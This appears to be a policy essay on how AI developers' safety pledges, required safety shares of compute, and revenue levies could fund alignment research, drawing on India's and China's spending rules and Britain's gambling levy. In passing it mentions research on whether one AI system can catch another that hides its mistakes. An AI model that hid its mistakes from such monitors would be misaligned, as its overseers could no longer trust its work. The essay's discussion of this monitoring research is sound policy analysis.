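In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards, as TIME's *Inside Anthropic* described in 2024. It also committed to pause training if its safeguards fell behind.

Amodei hoped the policy would start a "race to the top", in which competitors felt pressure to make similar commitments and governments eventually made them binding. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies. Recruitment is one source of pressure. When new employees chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he claims those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds this plausible but objects that Anthropic's approach also makes others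 race harder to build superintelligence.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause, so it would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The models of competition between developers help explain why, since a company that slows down alone can lose its position while removing only part of the danger. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company will let in outside evaluators even if its competitors don't, but wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry.

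There is a reasonable case for letting companies change such policies. Nobody yet knows how to manage the risks of advanced AI well, and Karnofsky (2024), who later joined Anthropic, argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that waiting for thorough research could take decades. He wanted companies to treat their early commitments like the first version of a product, trying them out and improving them as problems appeared. He suggested that critics should worry less about gaps in the first version and more about how often companies revise it and whether they resolve the questions they left open.

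His argument works well for technical details. If a test for dangerous biological knowledge turns out to be too easy, the company should replace it. But a promise to pause is meant to bind a company when pausing has become expensive. If the company can remove the promise at that point, outsiders can learn little from it about what the company will do. Someone applying Karnofsky's standard would therefore also have to check whether each revision made the policy stricter or weaker.

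Anthropic has sometimes done more than its promises required. In 2022, before it had any such policy, it held back the first Claude for more safety testing, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later. TIME estimated that this decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei has said that holding back Claude Mythos from February to June 2026 probably lost the company a large part of a several-month lead, according to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic still showed some restraint after the commitment ended, but outsiders had less to hold the company to.

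### Moving people to safety

Anthropic began moving staff from capability to safety in autumn 2026. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical employees had already moved, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and that more than 100 others were following, including some senior team leaders. They were to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards while the company delayed its next training run.

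Moving a researcher from capability work to safety work changes the ratio between the two groups more than hiring a new safety researcher does. Suppose a company has 900 capability researchers and 100 safety researchers, a ratio of 9 to 1. Hiring 100 more safety researchers lowers the ratio to 4.5 to 1, while moving 100 capability researchers to safety lowers it to 4 to 1. The extra benefit disappears if the company then fills the vacant capability jobs.

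A hundred people would have been a fifth of Anthropic in 2024, when it had around 500 employees, but the company is much larger now. Without a current total for its research staff, nobody can calculate what share of them a hundred people would be. Some of these employees will also be doing security work. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems, which should make its models harder to steal but doesn't make them better aligned.

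Anthropic is trying out a restriction on its AI researchers as well. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for capability research, though it may use it for alignment, safety and security work once it has cleared the model for internal use. It can still use older models for capability research during those 14 days. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which research belongs in which category, so the rule is only as strict as the company's definitions.

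Investors showed no clear sign of objecting to the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning it made headlines, although a stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

OpenAI's clearest change was in its use of computing power. Constantin reports that the company paused some frontier training in August 2026, while Anthropic saw no need to. A pause frees computing power, but the company can save it for its next training run or sell it to customers, so the pause counts as a shift towards safety only if safety researchers get to use what it frees.

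### Gifts to outside work

Developers also fund work outside their own companies. In December 2023 OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, announced $10 million in grants for research on aligning superintelligence. In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to contribute up to £200 million to a new British biosecurity laboratory, and the British government is adding £100 million, according to Nation.Cymru's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*.

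The laboratory will use AI to develop medical defences against new pathogens. This is the kind of protective technology Bostrom wanted to speed up, and it could save many lives if someone used AI to engineer a virus, but it won't help anyone find out whether a model is hiding its goals. The same British budget gave the AI Security Institute £120 million to develop standards for guarding against AI's dangers, but that money comes from taxpayers.

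The gift is large for a laboratory, but small compared with what its donors spend. At recent exchange rates, £200 million is less than Anthropic alone spent on computing and infrastructure in an average week of early 2026. The companies could also give less, since the gift is "up to" that amount.

A much larger sum may come from Anthropic's shares. The company is giving 5% of them to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). At the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, that stake would be worth about $48 billion. How much of this reaches safety research depends on what the fund chooses to support, since many other causes also benefit the public. While it holds the shares, the fund will have more to give away if Anthropic earns more. That could create a conflict of interest when it considers funding research that might persuade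 people to slow the company down.

Gifts can pay for work that has no customers, and outside researchers may be freer to publish bad news than employees are. But donors choose the subject and can stop paying. They may also cut their own safety budgets because someone else is now doing the work, an effect called crowding out. Nobody can rule this out without seeing the donor's internal safety spending before and after the gift.

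### What would make a pledge hold

OpenAI could have made its promise to the superalignment team much harder to evade by, for example, committing at least 20% of the computing hours it used for research to alignment in every quarter until July 2027. The required hours would then have grown with the company. If OpenAI had also published its definition of alignment research and the hours used each quarter, outsiders could have spotted a shortfall within months, without relying on former employees to tell journalists.

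Someone outside the company also has to check the numbers. METR (2026) did something similar in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it. A reader with only Anthropic's report might not have noticed either problem.

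However, outside reviewers depend on what the company lets them see. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators the same kind of access as employees have, but Mowshowitz believes they aren't providing all of it, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic says its evaluators will monitor the new measures, including how it divides its computing power. They would need records of individual projects to find relabelling, because a false label leaves the total unchanged.

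Finally, there has to be a penalty for breaking the promise. OpenAI lost respected researchers and some of its reputation over the superalignment team, but it didn't restore the team. Anthropic could drop its commitment to pause simply by publishing a new policy. A company could instead put money into an account and forfeit it to independent researchers if it misses its target, though few would volunteer to do this if their rivals didn't.

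A listed company also risks legal trouble if it misleads its shareholders. *Same Song, New Ticker* is skeptical of most of what Anthropic says about slowing down, but accepts that the company delayed some training, because it said so in its prospectus. This legal risk only discourages false statements, so a company can still cut its safety budget if it has told investors that it might.

Amodei doesn't think promises are enough either. He argues that even if most developers kept theirs, a single company that didn't could put the public at risk, so the law should require safeguards from all of them.

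## Requiring developers to spend a fixed share on safety

A government could require every frontier developer to put a set fraction of its money, computing power or staff into safety research, making developers' pledges a legal minimum. Rivals would face the same rule, so none would fall behind by obeying it. But somebody would have to define safety research and check the developers' figures. India and China have tried rules of a similar form, and some companies there met the target without doing what the government wanted.

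### The call for one third

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to devote "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to safety and ethical use. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are pioneers of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. The paper came out a week before Britain's AI Safety Summit, according to Reuters' *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say* (2023).

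Bengio and colleagues pointed to estimates that only 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety. They argued that training larger models with more computing power, which often improves capability, wouldn't solve the main safety problems. Few people had worked on many of these problems, so they thought more research might achieve a lot, but they didn't know whether it would succeed in time. They thought being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early.

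The paper gives no calculation for choosing a third rather than a quarter or a half. It calls a third comparable to spending on capability, although a company could still spend $2 on capability for every $1 on safety. At Anthropic's reported 6%, the ratio is nearly 16 to 1. Bengio and Hinton had earlier argued for spending up to $1 on safety for every $1 on capability, according to The Logic's *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety*.

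A group of Chinese and Western scientists repeated the call in a statement published in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. They asked leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI research spending to safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit research in at least the same proportion.

Recent American measures have put more weight on testing and oversight than on spending. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* proposes that Congress build on what California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have in common, and its list of minimum requirements begins with evaluations of severe risks. The White House Accord asks each company for internal controls, a team to make sure they work, an outside auditor and a board committee. A company could do all of this whether it spent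 2% or 40% of its research budget on safety.

### What a law would have to specify

A law would first need to specify which resource the share applies to. The call for one third applies it to money, which auditors already know how to count. But a company could inflate its safety spending by charging its safety team a high internal price for chips it already owns. If the law set a quota for staff instead, a company could meet it by giving engineers new job titles, and staff numbers would become less meaningful as AI agents do more of the research.

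Computing use is harder to fake than spending. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites research showing that outsiders can detect and measure computing use, and that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. It is much harder to tell whether the computing power is being used for safety research or capability research.

The law also has to say whether the share applies to all computing power or only to research. Gan found in one frontier developer's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of computing costs went to something other than serving paying customers. For a company that uses 73 of its 100 units of computing power for research, a one-third share would be about 24 units if it applied only to research and 33 if it applied to all computing power.

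The AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan used to model racing developers, published a much more detailed design, *How to pace the US frontier*, in August 2026. It would require each company to use a minimum share of its computing power to serve outside customers, for example 70%, and another minimum share for safety research, for example 25%. That would leave at most 5% for capability research.

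The law also has to define what counts as safety spending. Bengio and colleagues included research on honesty, interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, defences against AI-assisted attacks and work to reduce bias. A developer could meet much of the quota with research it would have done anyway to please customers.

The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability, and doubts that a regulator could separate them. It proposes making companies publish the research they count toward their safety quota. A company that used its quota for capability research would then pay the full cost and share the results with all its competitors. However, a company that had to publish everything might keep its best models and methods out of safety experiments to protect its secrets, which would make the research less useful.

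The proposal therefore starts with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capability. They would publish their results and most of their code, except for details such as a model's architecture. Researchers could ask an outside auditor to let them withhold more. The government would adjust the rules until the work produced safety progress without too much capability progress, and then raise the minimum to about 25%.

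The auditors would need nearly as much access as a trusted employee. The AI Futures Project suggests that interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to check how much computing power goes to customers, if the penalties were harsh. But if the definition of safety work is vague, harsh penalties could ruin an honest company because it classified a project differently from the auditor.

Under this plan, companies could also meet the quota by giving computing power to outside safety non-profits. But a company could choose friendly recipients or create its own non-profit, so the law would need to bar donors from controlling recipients. Outside researchers would also need access to frontier models for some of the most useful work.

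### What a larger share does in a race

Gan simulated three racing developers required to spend a fixed share of their computing power on safety research. Raising that share from 5% to 25% lowered the probability of catastrophe from 75.0% to 53.6%. If the developers also agreed to slow down together, the probability fell to 4.1%.

Five times as much computing power doesn't produce five times as much safety knowledge in this model. Compared with a 5% share, the speed of learning is

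0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Half of the original learning needs no dedicated computing power, so a larger share doesn't speed it up. The other half grows with the square root of the share. At a 25% share, researchers learn about 1.6 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × √5).

The developers also respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, the most the quota allows, and finish in about 16 months instead of 18. If they had kept their old speed, Gan's formulas would give a probability of about 46%, so the speedup cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit.

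In those 16 months, developers learn as much about safety as they would have in 26 months at the old share. A joint slowdown gives them 69 months, which lowers the probability of catastrophe to 5.8% even with a 5% safety share. Raising the share to 25% then lowers the probability by less than two more percentage points.

These results depend heavily on the assumed diminishing returns. If all safety learning grew with the square root of the share, including the half assumed to happen regardless of it, researchers would learn 2.2 times as fast at a 25% share. Gan's other formulas would then give a probability of about 32%, even with the remaining 75% of computing power going to capability. If learning grew in direct proportion to the share, researchers would learn five times as fast at 25%, and the probability would be below 4%, about as low as with a joint slowdown.

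Gan assumed the returns rather than estimating them from data. Extra computing power probably helps most with problems that have good tests, as in the experiments where AI agents fixed known alignment failures.

In the simulated race with a 25% safety share, developers give customers no computing power, because Gan's model leaves out what developers earn from customers during the race. A real company that did this would go bankrupt, so it couldn't cut customers' computing power that far. The AI Futures Project's minimum for customers would also make this illegal. The third and fourth rows of the table use Gan's formulas to estimate what a required safety share and this minimum would achieve together if all three developers complied.

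| Rule | Safety research | Capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 50% | 75% |
| Safety minimum only | 25% | 75% | 54% |
| Safety minimum and 70% for customers | 25% | 5% | about 12% |
| The same, if safety work also advances capability | 25% | 10% in effect | about 19% |
| Capability limit only | 5% | 5% | 40% |

(The 10% follows the AI Futures Project's assumption that safety research would advance capability as much as another 5% of computing power.)

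In this model, a safety share works much better if the law also limits what developers can do with the rest. But the law would then be more than a spending rule, because cutting capability research to 5% would lengthen development from 18 months to about 33.

A law could also specify where the extra computing power comes from. In the companion paper on allocating computing power, Gan compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. Customers lose service immediately if it comes from them. If it comes from research, they wait longer for better models and for any computing power that developers could give them once capability research ends. Taking it from research harms customers less if they couldn't use much of that freed computing power anyway.

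That paper covers a single regulated developer, so it leaves out the race between developers. Gan favours using more of the safety computing power early, because knowledge gained early reduces danger for longer. If the computing power is taken from customers and capability research is unchanged, an early burst of safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Gan also finds that committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless safety work also advances capability.

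### India's 2% rule

India's Companies Act of 2013 made larger companies spend at least 2% of their average profit over the previous three years on social causes, such as education, health and the environment, or explain why they hadn't. It applied to companies with annual profits above 50 million rupees (about $770,000) or with large sales or assets. *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) studied what happened when the rule took effect in the 2015 financial year.

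Dharmapala and Khanna estimated that the rule raised the proportion of affected companies reporting any social spending by about 33 percentage points. They had to assume that companies that reported nothing had spent nothing, because most companies didn't have to disclose this spending before 2015.

The data were better for the largest companies, whose spending the securities regulator had made public a year earlier. Of the 55 with complete figures, 45 had been spending less than 2% of profit, and their average rose from about 0.8% to 1.5%. The other ten had already met the target, and their average fell from 2.7% to 2.2%.

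The 45 companies spent 8.5 billion rupees more, and the ten spent 3.4 billion less. The cuts offset 40% of the increase, though total spending still rose by about 17%. This is the main evidence that a required minimum can lead companies already spending more to cut back. The ten may have treated 2% as the new normal, or generosity may have done less for their reputations once everyone had to give.

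Ten companies are a very small sample, and the rule covered every large company, so there was no comparison group. Companies with unusually high spending in one year also tend to spend less the next, regardless of the law. Dharmapala and Khanna tested for this and concluded that it probably didn't explain the fall.

The rule also had weak penalties. A company could avoid punishment by giving an acceptable explanation for not spending, but the law didn't make clear what counted as acceptable. A company that neither spent nor explained owed 10,000 rupees for the first day and 1,000 for each further day, or 374,000 rupees after a year. By comparison, a company with a steady profit of 50 million rupees would have had to spend 1 million on social causes. The fine was trivial for a much larger company, although officers who broke the rule could also be fined.

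Fewer of the affected companies advertised after the rule took effect, which suggests that some moved money from advertising to good works that would also improve their image. The drop was not statistically significant among smaller companies. Still, an AI developer might similarly move money from ordinary product testing to a safety project that produced much the same results.

### Relabelled research in China

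China's InnoCom programme offered a lower corporate tax rate to companies whose spending on research and development exceeded a certain share of their sales. The threshold varied with company size. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used tax records and found a significant increase in reported research spending, but estimated that 24.2% of all reported research spending was other spending relabelled as research.

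Chen and colleagues explained in an earlier summary that some companies relabelled administrative costs as research and development. One of the researchers, Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato, called this "gaming the system a little bit" in the Duke Chronicle's *Chinese companies leverage 'research and development' for tax cuts, study finds* (2018).

If AI developers relabelled at the same rate, a reported safety share of 25% would mean a real share of about 19%. They might well relabel more. An office manager's salary clearly isn't research, and an inspector can find it in the accounts. It's much harder to show that a project to make coding agents more reliable is a capability project, especially when the developer can describe a real safety benefit.

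Despite the relabelling, the economists concluded that the programme would be justified if it brought even modest benefits to other companies. They also found that where relabelling was common, thresholds like the one a required safety share would set worked better than ordinary tax credits. A likely reason is that a company gains nothing from relabelling more spending once it has passed the threshold, while a tax credit rewards every extra yuan relabelled.

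The Chinese programme was voluntary, however, so a company far below the threshold could pay the normal tax rate instead. If a safety share were compulsory, a developer far below it would have to hire safety researchers quickly, cut its capability research or relabel some of that research as safety work, and relabelling would be the cheapest option.

### The case for an imperfect share

Supporters can reply that spending rose in both countries despite the evasion. A compulsory share would also remove much of the competitive disadvantage of doing more safety research, since rivals would have to do the same. The AI Futures Project adds that limits on computing power would apply to all frontier companies equally, so a government couldn't use them to punish a company it disliked.

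The burden wouldn't be exactly equal, because a developer already above the minimum would give up nothing. Foreign developers might escape the rule entirely. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones somewhat, because the American models and methods they could copy or steal would be less capable. But Gan's simulation shows that a safety share alone may not slow anyone.

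Companies would also have to disclose how they divide their computing power, which they rarely do now. Even if the quota did little at first, outsiders could see from the figures which companies neglected safety and whether the share was falling. Dharmapala and Khanna could detect the cuts by India's most generous companies only because disclosure began a year before the rule. A government that wants to learn what a required safety share does should therefore collect figures for at least a year before enforcing it.

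Other design choices could deal with particular failures, though each has a cost.

| Failure | Possible remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Developers relabel capability work | Make them publish the results and most of the code | They may keep secret methods out of safety research |
| Careful developers cut back to the minimum | Forbid sharp reductions from one year to the next | They may hesitate to increase safety work temporarily |
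| Developers pay the fine instead | Charge more than the missing research would have cost | Honest disputes over definitions become expensive |
| Developers run pointless experiments to use up the quota | Let independent researchers use some of the computing power | Outsiders need secure access to frontier models |
| Developers race faster with what remains | Reserve a minimum share for customers | Useful new capabilities arrive later |

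The size of the minimum also affects which failure is more likely. If the law required 5% of research computing, a company like Anthropic, at 6%, could do slightly less than before and still comply. If it required a third, few developers could comply quickly without relabelling other work as safety. Starting low and raising the minimum on a published schedule would give developers time to hire people and find worthwhile projects, and auditors time to learn to recognise false labels, but it would also give companies several years to lobby against the next increase.

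## Levies on developers to fund independent safety research

A levy requires developers to pay into a fund reserved for safety research, and someone else decides how to spend it. Under a required safety share, by contrast, the developer hires the researchers and picks the projects itself. A developer can't avoid a levy by relabeling other work as safety research, so nobody has to inspect its projects to check that it complied.

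The hard part of a levy is managing the money after it is collected. The people who run the fund have to choose useful research, get outside researchers access to developers' models, and keep politicians from diverting the money to other uses.

### From a company's accounts to a published result

Suppose a country charges frontier developers 1% of their annual revenue, so a developer with revenue of $10 billion owes $100 million. Each spring, developers report the previous year's revenue, and the tax authority compares the figures with their audited accounts. It then collects the money and passes it to a fund that can legally spend it only on independent safety research.

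The fund's board then invites proposals. A university team might ask for $3 million over three years to test whether one AI system can reliably catch another that hides its mistakes. Other researchers review the proposal, the board approves it, and a developer lets the team study its models. The team publishes its findings, so every developer can use the method if it works. The developer whose models it studied can ask the team to leave out details that would help criminals, but can't stop publication just because the result is embarrassing.

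In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity, to share AI's burdens and benefits more fairly, and to pay for public oversight. A tax meant to discourage harm should equal the monetary value of the harm that a little more of the activity does to other people. Nobody knows that value when the harm is a small chance of catastrophe. A levy that funds research is easier to set because it only has to raise what good research costs.

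Governments have raised money from risky industries before. Faivre and Cen mention that fees on American tobacco companies help pay to regulate them, and that California used part of a tobacco tax increase to teach schoolchildren about tobacco. A levy could use the auditors and accountants that tax authorities and companies already have. The US Congress can also pass tax bills by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other bills need a larger majority to get past a filibuster in the Senate.

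A small levy may not make developers more careful. Faivre and Cen warn that a company may treat a tax as the price of carrying on as before. A 1% charge on revenue gives a developer almost no reason to slow down, so the levy's value depends on the research it funds.

### Choosing what to charge for

A levy on profit would raise very little at the moment, though it may seem the fairest kind. Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. About $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge, which arose because the company's rise in value increased what it owed to holders of notes and similar claims. Its operating loss, which excludes that charge, was $693 million.

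According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. A 1% levy on operating profit would have raised about $10 million in the second quarter and nothing in the third. A 1% levy on revenue would have raised $116 million and $170 million. A developer can also reduce its profit by buying more computing power, so a profit levy might charge the fastest-expanding companies the least.

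Revenue is much harder to hide, but the law still has to define it. OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated theirs differently, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company that keeps $20. One developer might record $100 of revenue and another $80, and a levy would have to treat them alike. Google poses a bigger problem because it uses AI in its search engine and earns money from the advertisements shown there. Faivre and Cen suggest that tax authorities could rely on companies' marketing claims, which would also discourage companies from calling everything AI.

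Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens, mainly to replace the taxes governments would lose if AI took over people's jobs. The tax would be a percentage of what the developer bills for using a model. The cloud company running the model would check the token count and report the tax due. If it couldn't verify the count, it would charge the average for that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model had produced its answers.

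Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two steps don't work yet. A developer could bill its customers for more tokens than it reported to the government, or use reasoning tokens that the auditor can't see. A company that ran a free open-weight model on its own computers would buy no tokens. The number of tokens in the same sentence can also differ between languages and between companies' models.

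But if the token tax is a percentage of the bill, the authorities could check the bills instead of the tokens. The tax would then work much like a levy on revenue, except that Irwin and colleagues would charge only final consumers. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, so a safety fund that also exempted them could lose most of its income.

A levy on the computing power used in training comes closest to charging developers for the danger they create. Cloud companies could report how much their customers use, but the largest developers can build their own data centres, and any developer can train a model abroad. A threshold that spared small companies would tempt larger ones to stay just below it. The levy would also make alignment training more expensive unless the law exempted it, and an exemption would again give developers a reason to relabel capability work as alignment.

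Better algorithms would also reduce what developers owe under a compute levy. Irwin and colleagues give the example of a developer that halves the computing needed to produce 1,000 tokens. Its compute tax would fall by half, although the model would be just as useful. Similarly, a developer that found a way to train an equally dangerous model with half the computing would pay half as much, so the government would have to keep raising the rate.

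Finally, a government could require developers to hand over some of their shares. A listed company's shares have a public price, and a company can issue new ones without spending cash. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and that Anthropic is aiming for $1.4 trillion when it lists. At those valuations, a 1% stake in each company would be worth $26.5 billion in total. A fund that spent 4% of this each year would have about $1.06 billion for research. However, the fund would lose money if the shares fell, which could happen if its own researchers found something alarming.

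| Base | Measuring it | Avoiding it | Passing it on to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Fairly easy for companies that sell only AI | Bundle AI with other products | Likely, if rivals pay too |
| Profit | Possible, but accounts can mislead | Spend more, or report the profit in another country | Less likely |
| Training compute | Possible with help from cloud companies | Train abroad or stay below a threshold | Mostly indirect, through the cost of future models |
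| Tokens sold | Easy from bills, hard from token counts | Under-report tokens or run an open-weight model | Likely, if rivals pay too |
| Company shares | Easy for listed companies | Split the company or move its headquarters | Unlikely, because shareholders bear the cost |

Whether customers pay for a levy depends mostly on whether it rises with each sale. A tax on tokens gives developers a reason to raise prices because it makes each extra token more expensive to provide, while a one-off transfer of shares costs the same however much the company later sells. Developers will also struggle to raise prices if customers can switch to a rival that doesn't pay the levy.

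For a safety fund, I would be misleading to call any of these bases perfect, but revenue has the fewest disadvantages.

### One percent of revenue

A useful comparison is Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government. Its budget was £66 million ($88 million at about $1.34 to the pound) in 2025–26 and is due to be £60 million ($80 million) a year after that until 2029–30, according to DSIT, the British science ministry.

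| Period | OpenAI's revenue | Anthropic's revenue | 1% of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $13.07 billion | $4.59 billion | $177 million |
| July to September 2026 | $10 billion (unconfirmed) | $16.96 billion (unaudited) | $270 million |
| A full year at the same rate | $40 billion | $67.8 billion | $1.08 billion |

The figures for 2025 are the most reliable. *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026) takes OpenAI's figure from leaked audited accounts that the Financial Times verified. Anthropic's comes from its prospectus, and American rules require auditors to check the annual accounts in a prospectus but not the quarterly ones. OpenAI's figure for the third quarter of 2026 comes from one unnamed person, and the company declined to comment.

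A 1% levy would have raised about twice the Institute's budget in 2025. At third-quarter 2026 sales levels, it would raise the Institute's annual budget of £60 million in about four weeks. If the government spreads the extra £120 million it promised in October over four years, the levy would still raise about nine times the Institute's annual budget.

A levy of 1% of revenue would be small compared with what developers spend on research. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, and 1% of its revenue would have been 0.7% of that. To raise a third of its research budget, the fraction Bengio and colleagues wanted developers to spend on safety, a levy would have had to take 49% of OpenAI's revenue. A levy can therefore pay for a large independent field of research, but it can't replace safety work inside the companies.

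### What recent proposals would pay for

None of the best-known AI taxes and levies proposed in 2025 and 2026 appears to reserve money for alignment research. Senator Bernie Sanders wants large AI companies to pay a one-time tax in shares, which would start a publicly owned investment fund. Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would use contributions from technology companies to help workers, build infrastructure and limit environmental damage. According to Faivre and Cen, Senator Elizabeth Warren, who is concerned about data centres' energy use, has also called for an AI tax, and Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax on data centres' electricity.

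Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, proposed a levy on the revenue of every commercial AI provider operating in Europe, including American and Chinese ones. The money would go to a European fund for new content and the cultural sector, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*. In return, developers would get protection from lawsuits over training models on online material. A safety levy could take a similar form, but paying it shouldn't protect developers from lawsuits over accidents.

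The omission of alignment research isn't surprising. Workers who lose their jobs, musicians and people with high electricity bills know they have a claim on the money. A future catastrophe could hurt almost anyone, so few people have a particular reason to lobby for research that might prevent it.

Some of these funds could still support such research if legislators changed what the money can be used for. Faivre and Cen want AI taxes to help pay for testing, auditing and incident reporting, which are part of safety research in the wider sense. But a fund for "AI oversight" could spend all its money checking today's products without funding any research on aligning more powerful ones. To prevent this, the law would have to name alignment research as a purpose of the fund or guarantee it a minimum share.

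### Britain's gambling levy

Britain has already replaced the gambling industry's voluntary payments with a compulsory levy, which took effect in April 2025. Gambling companies previously had to give something towards research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm, but there was no minimum, and some gave trivial amounts. Online gambling companies now pay 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings, casinos and betting shops pay 0.5%, and some smaller parts of the industry pay as little as 0.1%.

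The Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, collects the money. Half goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British science, manages the research share. The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, more than the roughly £100 million a year the government had expected.

This shows that a government can collect a small levy from a whole industry without much trouble. It is too early to know whether the research will reduce gambling harm. The change also disrupted existing work. GambleAware, the charity that had distributed most of the voluntary donations, decided to close, and other charities had to seek money from new funders. An AI levy could similarly disrupt safety non-profits if donors stopped supporting them before the new fund made its first grants.

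A levy can also leave research with a small share of the money. Research gets only a fifth of this one, because there are strong reasons to fund treatment and prevention too. If an AI levy raised $1.08 billion and legislators divided it the same way, research would get about $216 million.

### America's Nuclear Waste Fund

A levy is no use if the money can't be spent on its purpose. From 1983, American nuclear power companies paid the federal government a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity they sold, and largely passed the cost on to their customers. In return, the government promised to start taking away their used fuel by 1998. It planned to bury the fuel under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but the state fought the plan and the Obama administration abandoned it. The United States still has no permanent place for the fuel.

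The fees brought in about $750 million a year. In 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the Energy Department to propose reducing the fee to zero, because the department had no proper estimate of what disposal would cost. Companies stopped paying in May 2014, but the fund has grown to more than $40 billion, largely through interest. The companies have had to store the waste themselves, and taxpayers have paid them more than $10 billion in damages because the government broke its promise to take it.

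Congress had to approve spending from the fund each year. Under its budget rules, the fees already counted as income, so using them for nuclear waste looked like new spending, while leaving them unspent made the government's finances look better.

Alignment research is less likely to stall completely, since it consists of many projects that don't all depend on a single site like the one in Nevada. But the same budget rules could leave the money unspent. A safer law would let the fund make grants without an annual vote and automatically reduce the levy if unspent money exceeded, say, two years of grants. This would give elected politicians less control, and Faivre and Cen point out that reserving money for one purpose makes it harder to respond when needs change. A review every five years would be a reasonable compromise.

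A levy can fail to increase research spending even if none of its revenue is diverted to other uses. If a levy gave the AI Security Institute £60 million a year, the British government could withdraw its own £60 million and spend it on roads. The law could discourage this by making levy money conditional on the government maintaining its existing support.

### Who chooses the research

Developers will try to influence a levy long before anyone awards a grant. Faivre and Cen expect them to lobby for exemptions and narrow definitions, and cite evidence that companies that lobby more tend to pay lower tax rates.

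Developers' influence over grants could be harder to notice. A grant board needs members who understand frontier models, and many such people have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to work for one. The board could favour work that developers would have done anyway and still describe every grant as alignment research.

Keeping current employees and shareholders of developers off the board would help, though the board could still ask them for technical advice. The board could also publish its reasons for each grant and let a separate funder spend part of the money. Supporters of a promising but awkward idea could then apply to one funder if the other's reviewers dismissed it.

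The AI Security Institute has the expertise to run one of these programmes. Mint notes that the institute has no commercial conflicts of interest, but also that its relationships with developers are voluntary. Because it needs a developer's permission to test the company's next model, it might hesitate to fund a study that could embarrass the company. A separate research council would risk less by funding one.

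A levy could also fund independent evaluators such as METR. Developers would pay for evaluations collectively, and no developer could punish an evaluator by withdrawing its contribution.

### How much money researchers can use

The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff on a budget of £66 million, which also covers other staff, computing and grants. At the same cost per technical employee, $1.08 billion would support about 1,200. Nobody could hire that many experienced alignment researchers in a year without taking most of them from other safety work.

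If the supply of safety researchers didn't grow, much of the money would just raise their pay. Better pay could still bring in people from capability research. Many of the Institute's staff took a pay cut to join, according to Mint, and presumably others with the right skills weren't willing to. Grants for doctoral students would also increase the supply, but a student who starts in 2027 may not finish until the 2030s.

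A levy could therefore start at 0.1% of revenue and increase on a published schedule. At recent sales, the starting rate would raise about $108 million a year. The fund could begin with scholarships, computing equipment and grants to established teams, then move to larger projects. If revenue kept growing quickly, even a constant 0.1% would soon pay for far more research.

AI agents may let researchers use more money than they could a few years ago. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments cost about $4 an hour, so $100 million would pay for 25 million hours of their work. But if the fund bought computing faster than it found people to design tests, it would mostly get more results that nobody had properly checked.

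### Access to frontier models

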